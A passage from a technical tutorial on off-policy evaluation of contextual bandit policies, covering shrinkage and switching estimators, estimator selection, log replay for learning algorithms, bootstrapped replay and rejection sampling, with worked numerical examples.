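- **Shrinking** uses ŵ = λw / (w² + λ). With λ = 10,000, a weight of 10 becomes 9.9, and so does a weight of 1,000. Events with huge weights count for very little, which makes sense only if the model is good there.
- **Switching** keeps w up to a threshold τ and uses 0 above it, so the estimate relies on the model alone for those actions. Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2016), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, proposed this method.

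All three give the direct method at one extreme of λ or τ and the doubly robust estimator at the other. Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, studies a smoother alternative that divides by pᵅ instead of the propensity p, with α between 0 and 1.

For a numerical case, suppose the target policy's choice had a propensity of 0.1 for 98% of visitors and 0.001 for the other 2%. Everybody clicks on it 5% of the time. The weights are 10 and 1,000. Errors are in percentage points:

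| Estimator | Bias | Root mean squared error, 100,000 events | Root mean squared error, 10 million events |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 0 | 0.39 | 0.039 |
| Doubly robust, model predicts 4% | 0 | 0.38 | 0.038 |
| IPS with weights capped at 100 | −0.09 | 0.24 | 0.093 |
| Switch above 100, model predicts 4% | −0.02 | 0.22 | 0.029 |
| Switch above 100, model predicts 10% for the 2% and 4% for the rest | +0.10 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

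With 100,000 events, every biased method is more accurate than both unbiased ones, even when the reward model is wrong by a factor of two where it matters. With 10 million, capping and the inaccurate reward model each have more than twice the error of IPS. Capping stops reducing the error at about 1.2 million events.

When rewards can't be negative, capped IPS underestimates a policy's value on average, and the underestimate is largest for policies that often choose rarely logged actions. Capped IPS can therefore rank a policy higher simply because it resembles the policy that collected the log.

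### Choosing an estimator without knowing the truth

We can't calculate the bias of a capped or switched estimate without knowing V(π). There are three main ways to choose anyway.

**Wang and colleagues choose the threshold that minimizes the estimated variance plus a bound on the squared bias.** For the bound, they assume that the model could be as wrong as the range of rewards allows for every action above the threshold. In the example, this allows a bias of 2 percentage points, so their rule would switch to the model only if the log had fewer than about 2,400 events, although switching would still be much better at 100,000. This caution limits the damage a bad model can do. On ten classification datasets, the method did better overall than IPS, the direct method and the doubly robust estimator, and its advantage grew when the researchers added noise to the rewards.

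Su and colleagues use less pessimistic estimates of the bias. They prove that, if the bounds hold, the selected estimator's mean squared error is at most that of the best unbiased candidate plus a term of order n^(−3/2). After tests in 108 conditions, they recommend trying both capping and shrinking, each with and without a reward model (r̂ = 0 when there is none). When they fit the model, they weight each event in proportion to w², so events with large weights count more.

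**Look for disagreement that noise cannot explain.** This is the idea behind SLOPE, a method that Su, Srinath and Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation*, developed. It puts the candidates in order of increasing bias and decreasing variance, draws a wide interval around each, and picks the last one for which all the intervals so far share a common point. For example:

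| Cap on the weights | Estimate | Interval | Common to all so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 3.4–6.6% | 3.4–6.6% |
| 100 | 4.8% | 3.9–5.7% | 3.9–5.7% |
| 30 | 4.4% | 3.7–5.1% | 3.9–5.1% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 3.0–3.8% | nothing |

SLOPE chooses the cap of 30. It guarantees that the error is within a constant factor of the best achievable bound on bias plus noise. That factor can be large, such as 18 when each interval is at least half as wide as the one before. The candidates must also be in the right order, which is easy to arrange for a series of caps but may be hard for unrelated estimators.

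In *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation* (2024), Cief, Kveton and Kompan choose among estimators by cross-validating each candidate against an unbiased estimator. The SLOPE paper had argued that cross-validation would fail, because measuring an estimator's error is itself an off-policy evaluation problem. Cief, Kveton and Kompan split the log at random, apply a candidate to one part and IPS or the doubly robust estimator to the other, and square the difference between the two estimates. After ten splits, they pick the candidate with the lowest average squared difference plus one standard error. On nine datasets, this avoided the worst estimator and on average did better than SLOPE. A biased estimator doesn't work as the reference, because it favours candidates with a similar bias.

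More splits can't fix an unrepresentative log. In the numerical case above, about 90% of logs of 100,000 events contain no click with a weight of 1,000. In those logs, the reference estimate is too low in every split, and the measured variance of IPS is too small. The second problem undermines the other two methods, so the variance formula for planning a log is safer.

### What recent work recommends

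Work from 2026 mostly favours the doubly robust estimator without elaborate tuning as the default. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) recommends it with sample splitting for logs of limited size. A team at the online marketplace Thumbtack uses it to compare ways of choosing push notifications. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, explain that their log is nearly uniform with known propensities, so it lacks the extreme weights that shrinkage is designed for. They avoid the direct method because it would make the result depend on the reward model again.

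Li compared six estimators on five datasets and also calls the doubly robust one a defensible default. When he replaced the exact propensities with estimated ones, IPS failed in 37% to 63% of settings, up from 6.3%, while the doubly robust estimator hardly changed. The two tuned hybrids mostly reduced to their untuned versions because no weight could exceed 50. The logs were simulated and had only two actions, so the results provide little evidence about sites with thousands.

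### When to keep the plain estimate

The simplest estimates are still the best choice in some cases. On a uniform log with rare clicks, the match average is almost as precise as a doubly robust estimate with a perfect model, and it doesn't require fitting a model. If the interval around an unbiased estimate is already narrow enough for the decision, capping the weights risks bias for precision that isn't needed. For bandits without contexts, *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) proves that the best switching rule eventually becomes plain importance weighting as the log grows.

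A plain estimate is also sensible when nobody trusts the reward model. Wang and colleagues proved that if contexts rarely repeat and the model isn't guaranteed to be accurate, no estimator can improve on the worst-case error of IPS by more than a constant factor. That constant may be large, though, and a decent model usually helps in practice.

Even when the doubly robust estimate is the main result, it is worth calculating IPS as well. The difference between them is

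V̂_IPS − V̂_DR = (1/n) Σ [ w r̂(a, x) − Σₐ π(a | x) r̂(a, x) ],

which doesn't involve the rewards and has expected value zero if the propensities are correct and overlap holds. If it is many standard errors from zero, the log probably has a fault that a better reward model would only hide.

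## Replaying the log to a policy that learns

The estimators so far use π(a | x), the probability that the target policy would have chosen the logged action. For a learning algorithm, this probability depends on which rewards the algorithm has already received.

Training the algorithm on 70% of the log and scoring the resulting policy on the other 30% does not show how well the algorithm would learn on a live site. Mandel, Liu and colleagues point out in *Offline Evaluation of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2016) that a live algorithm would have collected different training data, depending on how it balanced trying new actions against using the best one it knew. Letting the algorithm learn from every logged event has the same flaw. Because the logging policy did the exploring, an algorithm that never tries anything new could do well in such a test and then keep showing a poor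 article on the live site.

### The replay procedure

Replay gives the algorithm only the rewards it would have earned by its own choices. Langford and colleagues had already used matching actions to score fixed policies, and Li and colleagues set out the procedure for learning algorithms in 2010. On a uniform log it works as follows:

1. Start the algorithm with an empty history.
2. Take the next event from the log and give the algorithm the context x, but not the logged action or the reward.
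3. Let the algorithm choose an action.
4. If it chose the logged action, give it the reward, add the event to its history and add r to the total.
5. If it chose a different action, discard the event and leave the algorithm exactly as it was.
6. Stop after T retained events, or at the end of the log. The estimate is the total reward divided by the number of retained events.

Here is a replay of the eight-event log to a simple algorithm. The algorithm starts with article 1, keeps showing an article as long as visitors click on it, and moves to the next article when a visitor doesn't.

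| Event | Algorithm's choice | Logged article | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Discard |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Keep; click, so stay with article 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | Discard |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | Discard |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | Discard |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | Keep; no click, so move to article 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | Discard |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | Keep; click, so stay with article 2 |

The algorithm gets two clicks from three retained events, so the estimate of its average reward over three visits is 2/3. The visitor at event 3 clicked on article 3, but this click must not be used to update the algorithm, because on a live site it would have shown that visitor article 1.

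A discarded event should leave the algorithm's counters unchanged too. If the algorithm explores less as it serves more visitors, only retained events should count as visitors. Replay also delivers each reward immediately, whereas a live system may update only every few minutes. An analyst can imitate that delay by holding back the rewards and delivering them in batches.

### Why a replayed run is like a live one

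Theorem 1 of Li and colleagues concerns the whole history h_T, meaning the contexts, actions and rewards of the first T retained events. For every algorithm and every T,

P_replay(h_T) = P_live(h_T).

The theorem assumes that the log is uniform and that its events are independent draws from one distribution. The 2010 paper proves it by induction on the number of retained events. In the proof below, D(x, r₁, …, r_K) is the probability of a visitor with context x and rewards r₁, …, r_K, and A(a | x, h) is the probability that the algorithm chooses action a in context x after history h.

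1. **Start.** Before the first retained event, both histories are empty, so they have the same distribution.
2. **Induction hypothesis.** Suppose the first t − 1 retained events have the same distribution as in a live run. Hold them fixed and call them h.
3. **Look at the next log event.** The probability that it has context x and rewards r₁, …, r_K, that the algorithm chooses a, and that the logging policy chose a too, is D(x, r₁, …, r_K) × A(a | x, h) × 1/K.
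4. **If replay keeps the event,** divide by the total probability of keeping one. Summing the expression in step 3 over all visitors and actions gives 1/K, so the division leaves D(x, r₁, …, r_K) × A(a | x, h). This is the probability of the same visitor and choice on a live site.
5. **If replay discards the event,** the history is still h and the next log event is a fresh draw from D. Steps 3 and 4 apply again, however many events replay discards.
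6. **Combine.** The probability of a history of length t is the probability of its first t − 1 events times the probability of the last event given the others. Both factors are the same in replay as in a live run.

The factor 1/K cancels in step 4 only because it is the same for every context and action, so a non-uniform log first needs rejection sampling. Step 5 requires independent events, because otherwise the visitor after a discarded event might differ from the one who would have come next on the live site.

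Because the theorem covers whole histories, replay gives unbiased estimates of more than the average reward, such as how often the algorithm shows each article or how its click rate changes over its first T visits.

The theorem also assumes a constant number of actions. *contextual* (van Emden and Kaptein, 2018), a paper on software for testing bandit algorithms, reports that the pool on the Yahoo! page varied between 19 and 25 articles. Replay keeps an event with probability 1/19 when there are 19 articles and 1/25 when there are 25, so it gives about 30% more weight to periods with the smallest pool than to those with the largest. Li and colleagues did not formally analyse changing pools.

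#### How many events it takes

Each log event has a 1/K chance of being a match, so collecting T matches takes KT events on average. The theorem adds that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it takes no more than

2K(T + ln(1/δ)).

To derive this, let L = ln(1/δ). A log of 2K(T + L) events has 2(T + L) matches on average. Chernoff's inequality limits the probability of T or fewer matches to exp(−(T + 2L)² / (4(T + L))), which is at most exp(−L) = δ.

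With K = 20, T = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the average number of events needed is 1,000,000 and the bound is just over 2,000,000. The bound is very cautious for long runs. The standard deviation is √(K(K − 1)T), or about 4,400 here, so 1,010,000 events would be enough about 99% of the time.

#### When the log runs out

A finite log may run out before replay collects T matches. On a uniform log this doesn't bias the result, as long as the analyst chooses T beforehand. The chance of a match is 1/K whatever the algorithm has learned, so how well a run goes doesn't affect its chance of reaching T matches. Among logs with at least T matches, the first T retained events therefore have the same distribution as the first T events of a live run.

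The 2016 paper by Mandel and colleagues proves a more general result of this kind, for problems in which actions also affect later contexts. Their proof requires a constant probability of keeping each unit of data. In practice, the analyst can set T slightly below n/K. A log of a million events with K = 20, for example, will almost certainly have at least 49,000 matches.

### An algorithm that cycles through the actions

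An algorithm that shows articles 1 to K in turn and then starts again matches no more of the log, on average, than one that favours one article. It shows every article equally often, as the logging policy did, but at each event it chooses one particular article, and the logged article is the same with probability 1/K. It therefore takes K events on average to match article 1, another K to match article 2, and so on.

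Replay discards many rewards that would have been useful a few steps later. *The Queue Method* (Mandel, Liu and colleagues, 2015) saves them for later use, provided the algorithm ignores contexts. It puts the logged rewards for each action in a separate queue. When the algorithm chooses an action, it receives the next reward from that queue, and the run ends when it chooses an action whose queue is empty. With K = 20 actions and a million events, an algorithm that cycles through the actions would use about 99% of the log, compared with 5% under replay. The gain is much smaller for an algorithm that soon settles on one action, because the log contains only about 50,000 rewards for that action.

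Mandel and colleagues tested this on data from 4,396 players of an educational game with ten possible settings. They could run UCB (upper confidence bound) for much longer with queues than with replay. UCB estimates each action's average reward, adds a margin for uncertainty, and picks the action with the highest total. Queues had only a slight advantage with Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one. The version of replay in this test used rejection sampling, which can exploit an algorithm's randomness to keep more events.

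The queue method can be biased when the data runs out, unlike replay on a uniform log. Suppose a log has 990 rewards for article 1 and 10 for article 2. Runs in which the algorithm prefers article 2 end early, so any average for the 500th visit comes only from runs that preferred article 1. Mandel and colleagues limited this bias by reporting results only up to a length that at least 99.5% of runs reached.

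The queue method doesn't carry over directly to algorithms that use contexts. A stored reward came from a particular visitor, and the algorithm may be choosing for a different kind of visitor when it takes that reward from the queue.

### Weighting whole histories

Importance weighting can also handle a learning algorithm if we weight entire runs instead of single events. We cut the log into n/T pieces of T events each and run the algorithm through each piece, giving it the logged rewards. A piece has weight K^T if the algorithm's choices match the log at every event, and zero otherwise. The weighted average over the pieces is unbiased.

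The variance is the problem. Dudík and colleagues compare the two methods on a uniform log, for an algorithm that makes one definite choice at each event:

| Method | Order of the variance |
|---|---|
| Weighting whole histories | T K^T / n |
| Replay | K T / n |

These follow from the number of usable runs, since the variance of the average is roughly the variance of one run divided by the number of runs. A piece of T events matches throughout with probability 1/K^T, so the log provides about n/(T K^T) complete runs. Replay needs only about KT events per run, which gives about n/(KT) runs.

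With K = 20 and a million logged events, even runs of five visits are too long for whole-history weighting. The log divides into 200,000 five-event pieces, each with a 1 in 3.2 million chance of matching the policy's choices at every event. About 94% of such logs therefore contain no complete match and give an estimate of zero. From the same log, replay produces about 10,000 runs of five visits, or 50 runs of 1,000 visits.

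Replay is more efficient than whole-history weighting because it can skip a visitor without affecting the next one. But whole-history weighting still works when each action changes the next context, as with a series of treatments for one patient. Its variance may be acceptable if there are many patients and few treatments each.

Dudík and colleagues also found a use for the events that replay discards. The algorithm's rule for choosing actions doesn't change between matches, so every event in that interval can contribute to a doubly robust estimate of the rule's value. The extra events make the estimate more precise, but the algorithm doesn't learn from them. The benefit may be small on a uniform log if the algorithm chooses actions deterministically, because the discarded events then have importance weights of zero and add only the reward model's predictions.

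### How much a single run can vary

In the earlier example, where the first visitor's type decides what the algorithm shows everyone, the error of a single run is always 0.5, however long the log is. The average of m independent runs has a standard deviation of 0.5/√m, which is 0.05 for 100 runs.

More realistic algorithms can have a milder form of this problem. Suppose an algorithm shows each of two articles to 100 visitors, then shows every later visitor the one that got more clicks. If the true click rates are 4% and 5%, it picks the worse article about 37% of the time. A long run therefore has a click rate of about 4% or about 5%, while the expected value is about 4.6%. A live deployment would vary just as much, since replayed and live runs have the same distribution. A site that will deploy the algorithm only once should look at the spread of click rates across runs as well as their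 average.

To get m independent runs, we can cut the log into m parts of slightly more than KT events each. A hundred runs of 10,000 visits with K = 20 take about 20 million events. Reordering or resampling one log needs less data, but the runs share many clicks and differ less than independent runs would.

In 2011, Li and colleagues used resampling to test how stable replay is. They took more than four million visits from the randomised Yahoo! traffic of 1 May 2009, kept each with probability 0.5, and replayed the kept visits to an algorithm. They did this 100 times for each of three algorithms: epsilon-greedy with 40% random choices, UCB, and LinUCB, which works like UCB but predicts each article's click rate from the visitor's features with a linear model. The click rates in the table are multiples of an undisclosed constant.

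| Algorithm | Mean | Standard deviation | As % of mean | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 1.266 | 0.031 | 2.4% | 1.167 | 1.308 |
| UCB | 1.328 | 0.019 | 1.4% | 1.281 | 1.366 |
| LinUCB | 1.387 | 0.016 | 1.1% | 1.349 | 1.427 |

None of the three behaves like the counterexample. With about 20 articles, each run kept roughly 100,000 events. If the click rate were 4%, randomness in the clicks alone would produce a spread of about 1.1% in a test like this, so there is little sign that LinUCB's learning added much variation.

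The test makes replay look somewhat more stable than it is, because any two half-logs shared about half their events and all the data came from one day. For a fixed policy, the overlap reduces the spread by a factor of about √2 compared with separate logs of the same size. Even with the spreads in the table, a single run of each algorithm would rank epsilon-greedy above UCB about one time in twenty, if the runs were independent and their results roughly normal.

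Li and colleagues name three algorithms with proven limits on how far a run can deviate: UCB1 (a standard version of UCB), epoch-greedy and EXP3.P.

### Too little time to learn

A replayed algorithm learns from only about n/K events, so replay measures its early performance and can rank two algorithms differently than a longer live run would. Suppose one algorithm quickly reaches a click rate of 5% and stays there, while another has a rate of 3% for its first 2,000 visits and 6% after that. Replaying a log of 40,000 events with K = 20 gives each about 2,000 visits, so the first scores higher, at about 5% to 3%. Over 40,000 live visits, the second would average 5.85% and outperform the first.

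Nicol and colleagues show the same pattern in a simulation with ten articles. LinUCB has the better model but learns more slowly than UCB, which doesn't use the visitor's features. Replaying 20,000 events shows only the first 2,000 steps of a policy, which they call misleading for anyone interested in its performance over 20,000 visits.

If nothing changes over time, a log K times as long makes up for the discarded visits. But news articles last from a few hours to about two days, and their click rates fall as they age. Suppose K is 20, the pool of articles changes completely every day, and the site logs 40,000 random choices a day. Replay gives the algorithm about 2,000 visits with each pool. Another month of logs adds thirty pools, again with about 2,000 visits each. Nicol and colleagues describe this as running the algorithm in a world where time passes K times faster.

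Logging more visits per day helps because it gives the algorithm more experience with each pool. But if the site randomises only 5% of its traffic and replay keeps 1/20 of those visits, the replayed algorithm learns from one visit for every 400 it would learn from if deployed on all the traffic.

Some evidence suggests that this affects real comparisons. An algorithm much like UCB won a competition that used replay on a Yahoo! log, even though it ignored visitors' features. Nicol and colleagues think this effect is the most likely reason. In the original 2010 comparison, Li and colleagues had found that an algorithm that used features got 12.5% more clicks than a standard one that ignored them.

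Van Emden and Kaptein later repeated part of that comparison on the public version of the log. After one day of data, their results mostly agreed with the original ones. They then continued for about eight days in the setting with the least data, where the algorithms could learn from only 1% of the log. Epsilon-greedy rose from last place to third out of six, ahead of both versions of UCB that ignored features. A version of LinUCB that shares information between articles also lost its lead to one that learns about each article separately. Van Emden and Kaptein ran each algorithm once and did not explain the changes, some of which may be due to chance. Still, the ranking after one day was not a reliable guide to the ranking after eight days.

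### Bootstrapped replay

Nicol and colleagues proposed a way to give the algorithm a full-length run without collecting more data. It adapts the *bootstrap*, a statistical method that treats a sample as if it were the whole population and draws new samples from it. Their method is called Bootstrapped Replay on Expanded Data, or BRED:

1. Draw nK events at random from the log of n events, putting each one back after drawing it.
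2. Add a little random noise to each context. This step is optional.
3. Replay the expanded log to the algorithm, starting from an empty history. It keeps about one event in K, which gives it about n visits.
4. Record the average reward over the retained events.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 B times and average the B results.

Each event appears K times on average in the expanded log, so an algorithm that often chooses the same article will encounter the same visitors repeatedly. If its model is flexible, it can start to memorise who clicked. The noise in step 2, called *jittering*, makes this harder by slightly altering the contexts. Nicol and colleagues suggest reducing the noise in proportion to 1/√n, and in their simulation they used a standard deviation of 50/√n. With 20,000 events this is 0.35, compared with a little over 1 for the features themselves. Jittering suits numerical features like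 these, but it is harder to apply to a category such as the visitor's country.

The simulation compared estimates of LinUCB's click rate from logs of different sizes with the true value. BRED's error fell much faster than replay's as the logs grew. Jittering mattered most on small logs and made no difference for UCB, which ignores contexts.

For a test on real data, they divided a Yahoo! log into about 630 portions, each with a fixed pool of articles. To get a reference value for UCB in each portion, they replayed the full portion in 100 random orders and averaged the results. They then cut the portion to 1/K of its events and measured how closely each method estimated the reference value from the remaining data. BRED was more accurate than replay, which tended to underestimate the click rate on small portions because UCB had too few events to learn from. However, the reference value was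 itself a replay estimate from the same data, and the test covered only UCB, which ignores contexts.

#### What bootstrapping cannot supply

BRED lengthens the run without adding new clicks, and unlike replay, it is not exactly unbiased. Suppose all 20 articles have a true click rate of 4%, and a log of 20,000 events shows each about 1,000 times. By luck, the best-looking article will have a click rate of about 5.2% in the log. That article really is the best one in the expanded log, so an algorithm that finds it can score well above 4%, which no algorithm could do on average on the live site. Replay doesn't have this bias, because each retained event is a visitor new to the algorithm. With a million events the bias is much smaller, since the best-looking article would have a rate of about 4.2%.

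The spread of the B results approximates how much live runs of n visits would differ from one another, which is what Nicol and colleagues set out to measure, but it can be much smaller than the error of the estimate. For a fixed policy that makes one definite choice per context, with a click rate of 4%, K = 20 and n = 1,000,000, the B results would have a standard deviation of about 0.0002, while the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.0009, the same as the match average's.

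Nicol and colleagues prove their theorems about BRED only for algorithms whose policy stays fixed. They argue that a reasonable algorithm eventually settles on a policy, after which similar results should apply, but they offer no guarantee for the period when it is still learning.

Finally, resampling mixes events from different times, so it requires a period when the articles and the visitors' tastes stay roughly constant. On a changing site, the analyst has to apply BRED separately to successive windows of the log. A long window mixes events from before and after changes that the algorithm would have had to adapt to, but shortening it leaves fewer clicks and makes the estimates noisier.

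## Rejection sampling when the log is not uniform

Replay works because every action appears equally often in a uniform log. On any other log, the matching events over-represent the actions the site favoured, so a learning algorithm would learn from the wrong mix of visitors. Rejection sampling corrects this by discarding some of the over-represented events at random. Li and colleagues noted in 2010 that it extends replay to any randomised logging policy, though it leaves less data, but they did not give the details.

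### The acceptance rule

Keep each event with probability

c × π(a | x) / p,

where c is a constant no larger than the smallest value of p(a | x) / π(a | x) over all contexts and all actions π might choose. This limit ensures that the probability of keeping an event never exceeds 1. On a uniform log with a deterministic policy, we can set c = 1/K. The rule then keeps every match and nothing else, which is replay.

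The kept events have the same distribution as live traffic under π. As before, let D(x, r₁, …, r_K) be the probability of a visitor with context x and rewards r₁, …, r_K.

1. The probability that an event has this visitor, that the logging policy chose action a, and that we keep the event is D(x, r₁, …, r_K) × p(a | x) × c π(a | x) / p(a | x). The propensity cancels, leaving c × D(x, r₁, …, r_K) × π(a | x).
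2. Summing over all actions and visitors gives c, because the probabilities in π and in D each add up to 1. The acceptance rate is therefore exactly c, whatever the policy.
3. Dividing the result of step 1 by c gives D(x, r₁, …, r_K) × π(a | x), the probability of the same visitor and action on a live site.

For a learning algorithm, A(a | x, h) replaces π(a | x), and the induction for replay still holds with c in place of 1/K. Collecting T events takes T/c log events on average, and with probability at least 1 − δ it takes no more than 2(T + ln(1/δ))/c. The smaller requirement that Dudík and colleagues state, (T + ln(e/δ))/c, is too small. With T = 5,000, c = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, it is 100,080 events, and a log of that size would yield fewer than T events nearly half the time. About 103,500 events would be enough 99% of the time.

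The constant c must be the same for every context. In the earlier log of 10,000 events, young visitors saw the target policy's choice with probability 0.5 and older visitors with probability 0.1. If we used c = 0.5 for young visitors and c = 0.1 for older visitors, we would keep all 3,000 matches and get the biased average of 7.3% again. With c = 0.1 for everyone, we keep 500 matches from each group, with 40 clicks from young visitors and 20 from older visitors on average. This gives the correct average of 60/1,000, or 6%.

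### Thinning the log first

Another way to evaluate the policy is to thin the log until it is uniform and then replay it. Let p_min be the smallest propensity of any action in any context. If we keep each event with probability p_min/p, where p is the propensity of the logged action, every action has the same probability, p_min, of being logged and kept in every context. With K actions, the thinned log contains a share K × p_min of the original log. A deterministic policy matches 1/K of those events, so the final acceptance rate is p_min.

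Applying the rule directly gives the same rate if the policy sometimes chooses the action with the smallest propensity, because the smallest ratio p/π is then p_min and we keep each match with probability p_min/p. If the policy never chooses that action, the direct rule can use a larger c.

If an epsilon-greedy site with ten articles shows a random one on a third of visits and the best one otherwise, the smallest propensity is 0.033, so rejection sampling keeps 3.3% of the log when evaluating a deterministic algorithm. Replaying only the random third also keeps 3.3% of the full log, so a site that flags its random draws can skip rejection sampling and replay the flagged events.

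### An example with three actions

Suppose a site chose among three actions with probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 for every visitor, and logged 100,000 events. A deterministic policy chooses the actions in 70%, 20% and 10% of contexts respectively. The smallest ratio is 0.05, so c = 0.05.

| Action | Propensity | Share of contexts where π chooses it | Matches | Probability of keeping a match | Events kept |
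|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 70% | 56,000 | 1/16 | 3,500 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 20% | 3,000 | 1/3 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 10% | 500 | 1 | 500 |
| Total | | 100% | 59,500 | | 5,000 |

Thinning first would leave 15,000 events, 5,000 for each action, of which a third would match.

The policy matches about 59,500 events, but we can keep only 5,000 of them. Keeping them all would bias the result. Suppose visitors click 3%, 6% and 8% of the time when the policy chooses actions 1, 2 and 3. The policy's value is then 4.1%, but the average over all the matches is 3.2%, because 94% of the matches come from action 1. The 5,000 kept events contain the actions in the same proportions as the policy chooses them, so their average is 4.1%.

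Weighting uses all 59,500 matches. The mean squared weight is 0.7/0.80 + 0.2/0.15 + 0.1/0.05 = 4.21, so the effective sample size is 100,000/4.21, or about 23,800. With the click rates above, the self-normalised estimate has a standard error of 0.16 percentage points, compared with 0.28 for the average over the kept events.

Rejection keeps much more of the log when the policy is random. Suppose a policy chooses the three actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in every context. Its overall proportions are the same as the deterministic policy's, but the smallest ratio p/π is now 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, and we keep 50,000 events instead of 5,000. This requires using the policy's probabilities directly. If we instead draw one action from the policy at each event and look for a match, the choice at each event is again deterministic and we keep only 5,000. When the policy is the same as the logging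 policy, every ratio is 1 and we keep the whole log.

### Why weighting is better for a fixed policy

Weighting never has a smaller effective sample size than rejection. Let w_max be the largest weight, so that c is at most 1/w_max. No weight exceeds w_max and the average weight is 1, so

E[w²] ≤ w_max × E[w] = w_max.

Therefore

n_eff = n / E[w²] ≥ n / w_max ≥ c n,

and c n is the expected number of events that rejection keeps. The two are equal only if c = 1/w_max and every weight is either 0 or w_max, as on a uniform log with a deterministic policy.

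The same argument applies to the variance, which, unlike effective sample size, depends on the rewards. In a large log, the self-normalised estimator has variance E[w²(r − V)²]/n. This is at most w_max × E[w(r − V)²]/n, where E[w(r − V)²] is the variance of a single reward under the target policy. The average over the kept events has variance E[w(r − V)²]/(c n), which is at least as large as that bound because c ≤ 1/w_max.

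Rejection sampling gives each event the same expected contribution as importance weighting, but the random draw adds variance. For example, an event with a weight of 1.25 counts for 1.25 under weighting. Under rejection with c = 0.05, it has a 1/16 chance of counting for 20 and otherwise counts for nothing.

### Why a learning algorithm needs rejection

With a learning algorithm, each event either enters the history or doesn't, and this affects every later choice. Mandel and colleagues considered weighting events instead of rejecting some of them. This would work in theory, but we would have to track what the algorithm would do with and without each event, and just twenty events could produce about a million different histories.

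Giving the algorithm each event once with a large weight does not solve this. If it learns from a visitor with a weight of 20, it updates as if 20 similar visitors had all made the same decision, so it is likely to become too confident.

Another option is to adapt the algorithm to learn from importance-weighted losses, as an exercise in Seldin's textbook does with two standard algorithms, UCB1 and EXP3. (EXP3 chooses actions at random, favouring those with low estimated losses.) This uses every event in the log, but it evaluates the adapted algorithm rather than the original, which would choose its own actions on a live site and receive less noisy feedback. Seldin calls importance weighting more versatile because the textbook's version of rejection sampling requires a uniform log, but the acceptance rule above removes that restriction.

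At Thumbtack, Lee and colleagues use replay only to see how fast an algorithm learns when trained on different measures of success. Because replay keeps so few events, they look at the shape and order of the learning curves and ignore the values.

#### Changing c during a run

A learning algorithm's probabilities change as it learns, so the largest valid c changes too. Recalculating c after every kept event still gives the next kept event the right distribution, but it makes the acceptance rate depend on what the algorithm has learned, which can cause bias when the log is finite.

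Suppose an algorithm tries all three actions in the example and then settles on one for everybody. If it settles on action 1, c rises to 0.80 and another 1,000 visits take about 1,250 log events, compared with about 20,000 if it settles on action 3. With 10,000 events left, only the runs that settled on common actions would finish, which causes the same bias as in the queue method.

Using c = 0.05 throughout avoids this, because every run then has the same chance of finishing, but it can discard most of the data. When Mandel and colleagues tested a fixed constant on whole sequences of actions in an educational game, it typically kept almost none of them. The alternative is to let c vary and report results only up to a length that nearly all runs reach.

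#### When actions change the next context

In a game or a course of treatment, an action affects what happens next, so the next event in the log may come from a different situation than the one the new policy has reached. Mandel and colleagues handle this with *per-state rejection sampling*. They sort the log into one queue for each state, such as a level of the game, and apply the acceptance rule to the queue for the current state. Each kept event determines the next state, and the run ends when it reaches a state whose queue is empty. Because the current state is already fixed, rejection only has to correct the distribution of actions, so c can differ between states. The method fails when almost every logged state is unique, since each queue then holds about one event. Tang, Vieira Frujeri and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Data-Driven Offline Simulations for Online Reinforcement Learning*,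 trained a neural network to group similar observations into states. In a small grid world, the resulting learning curves were nearly as accurate as those from the true states, and the simulations ran almost as long.

### DR-ns: learning from the kept events and scoring them all

As with replay, discarded events can still help to score an algorithm. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2012), in *Sample-efficient Nonstationary Policy Evaluation for Contextual Bandits*, combined this idea with rejection sampling in a method called DR-ns (doubly robust, nonstationary). The method can also keep more events by letting c exceed its valid limit, which adds some bias. Its two settings are c_max, the highest value c may take, and q, a small number such as 0.01.

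1. Start the algorithm with an empty history. Set c = c_max, and set the total score R and the total weight C to zero.
2. Take the next event and calculate A(a | x, h), the algorithm's current probability of choosing the logged action.
3. Calculate the event's doubly robust score, using A(a | x, h) as the target probability. Add c times this score to R and add c to C.
4. Add the ratio p / A(a | x, h) to a list.
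5. Keep the event with probability c × A(a | x, h) / p, or with certainty if this is above 1. If it is kept, let the algorithm learn from it, then set c to the q-quantile of the list or to c_max, whichever is smaller. If it is rejected, leave the algorithm and c unchanged.
6. Stop after T kept events. The estimated average reward is R/C.

If c is valid, it takes 1/c events on average to keep one. Each of these events has weight c in the total, so each step of the algorithm has a combined weight of about 1, as it should.

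With q = 0, c is the smallest ratio found so far. The estimate is then unbiased only in the long run, since the smallest ratio may not appear until late in the log. With q = 0.05, about 5% of the ratios are below c. The log needs to contain the propensity of only the chosen action.

#### What a larger c costs

Raising c from 0.05 to 0.15 in the three-action example increases the number of kept events from 5,000 to 14,000. We now keep 10,500 events with action 1 and 3,000 with action 2, but action 3 still has only 500 matches, so its share of the kept events falls from 10% to 3.6%. The average click rate of the kept events is 3.8%, while the policy's value is 4.1%.

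Dudík and colleagues measure this distortion with a quantity they call the bias mass. For a given policy and c it equals

ε = E[ Σₐ max(0, π(a | x) − p(a | x)/c) ],

which is 0.1 × (1 − 0.05/0.15) = 0.067 here. The acceptance rate is c(1 − ε), or 0.15 × 0.933 = 0.14.

For a learning algorithm, each distorted event can also affect later choices. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the bias mass never exceeds ε, Dudík and colleagues prove that the bias in the total reward over T steps is at most

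T(T + 1)/2 × ε/(1 − ε).

The proof adds up the errors as follows:

1. The distribution of a single kept event differs from the correct one by at most 2ε/(1 − ε), adding up the absolute differences over all contexts and actions.
2. These differences accumulate, so before step t the distribution of histories is off by at most 2ε(t − 1)/(1 − ε).
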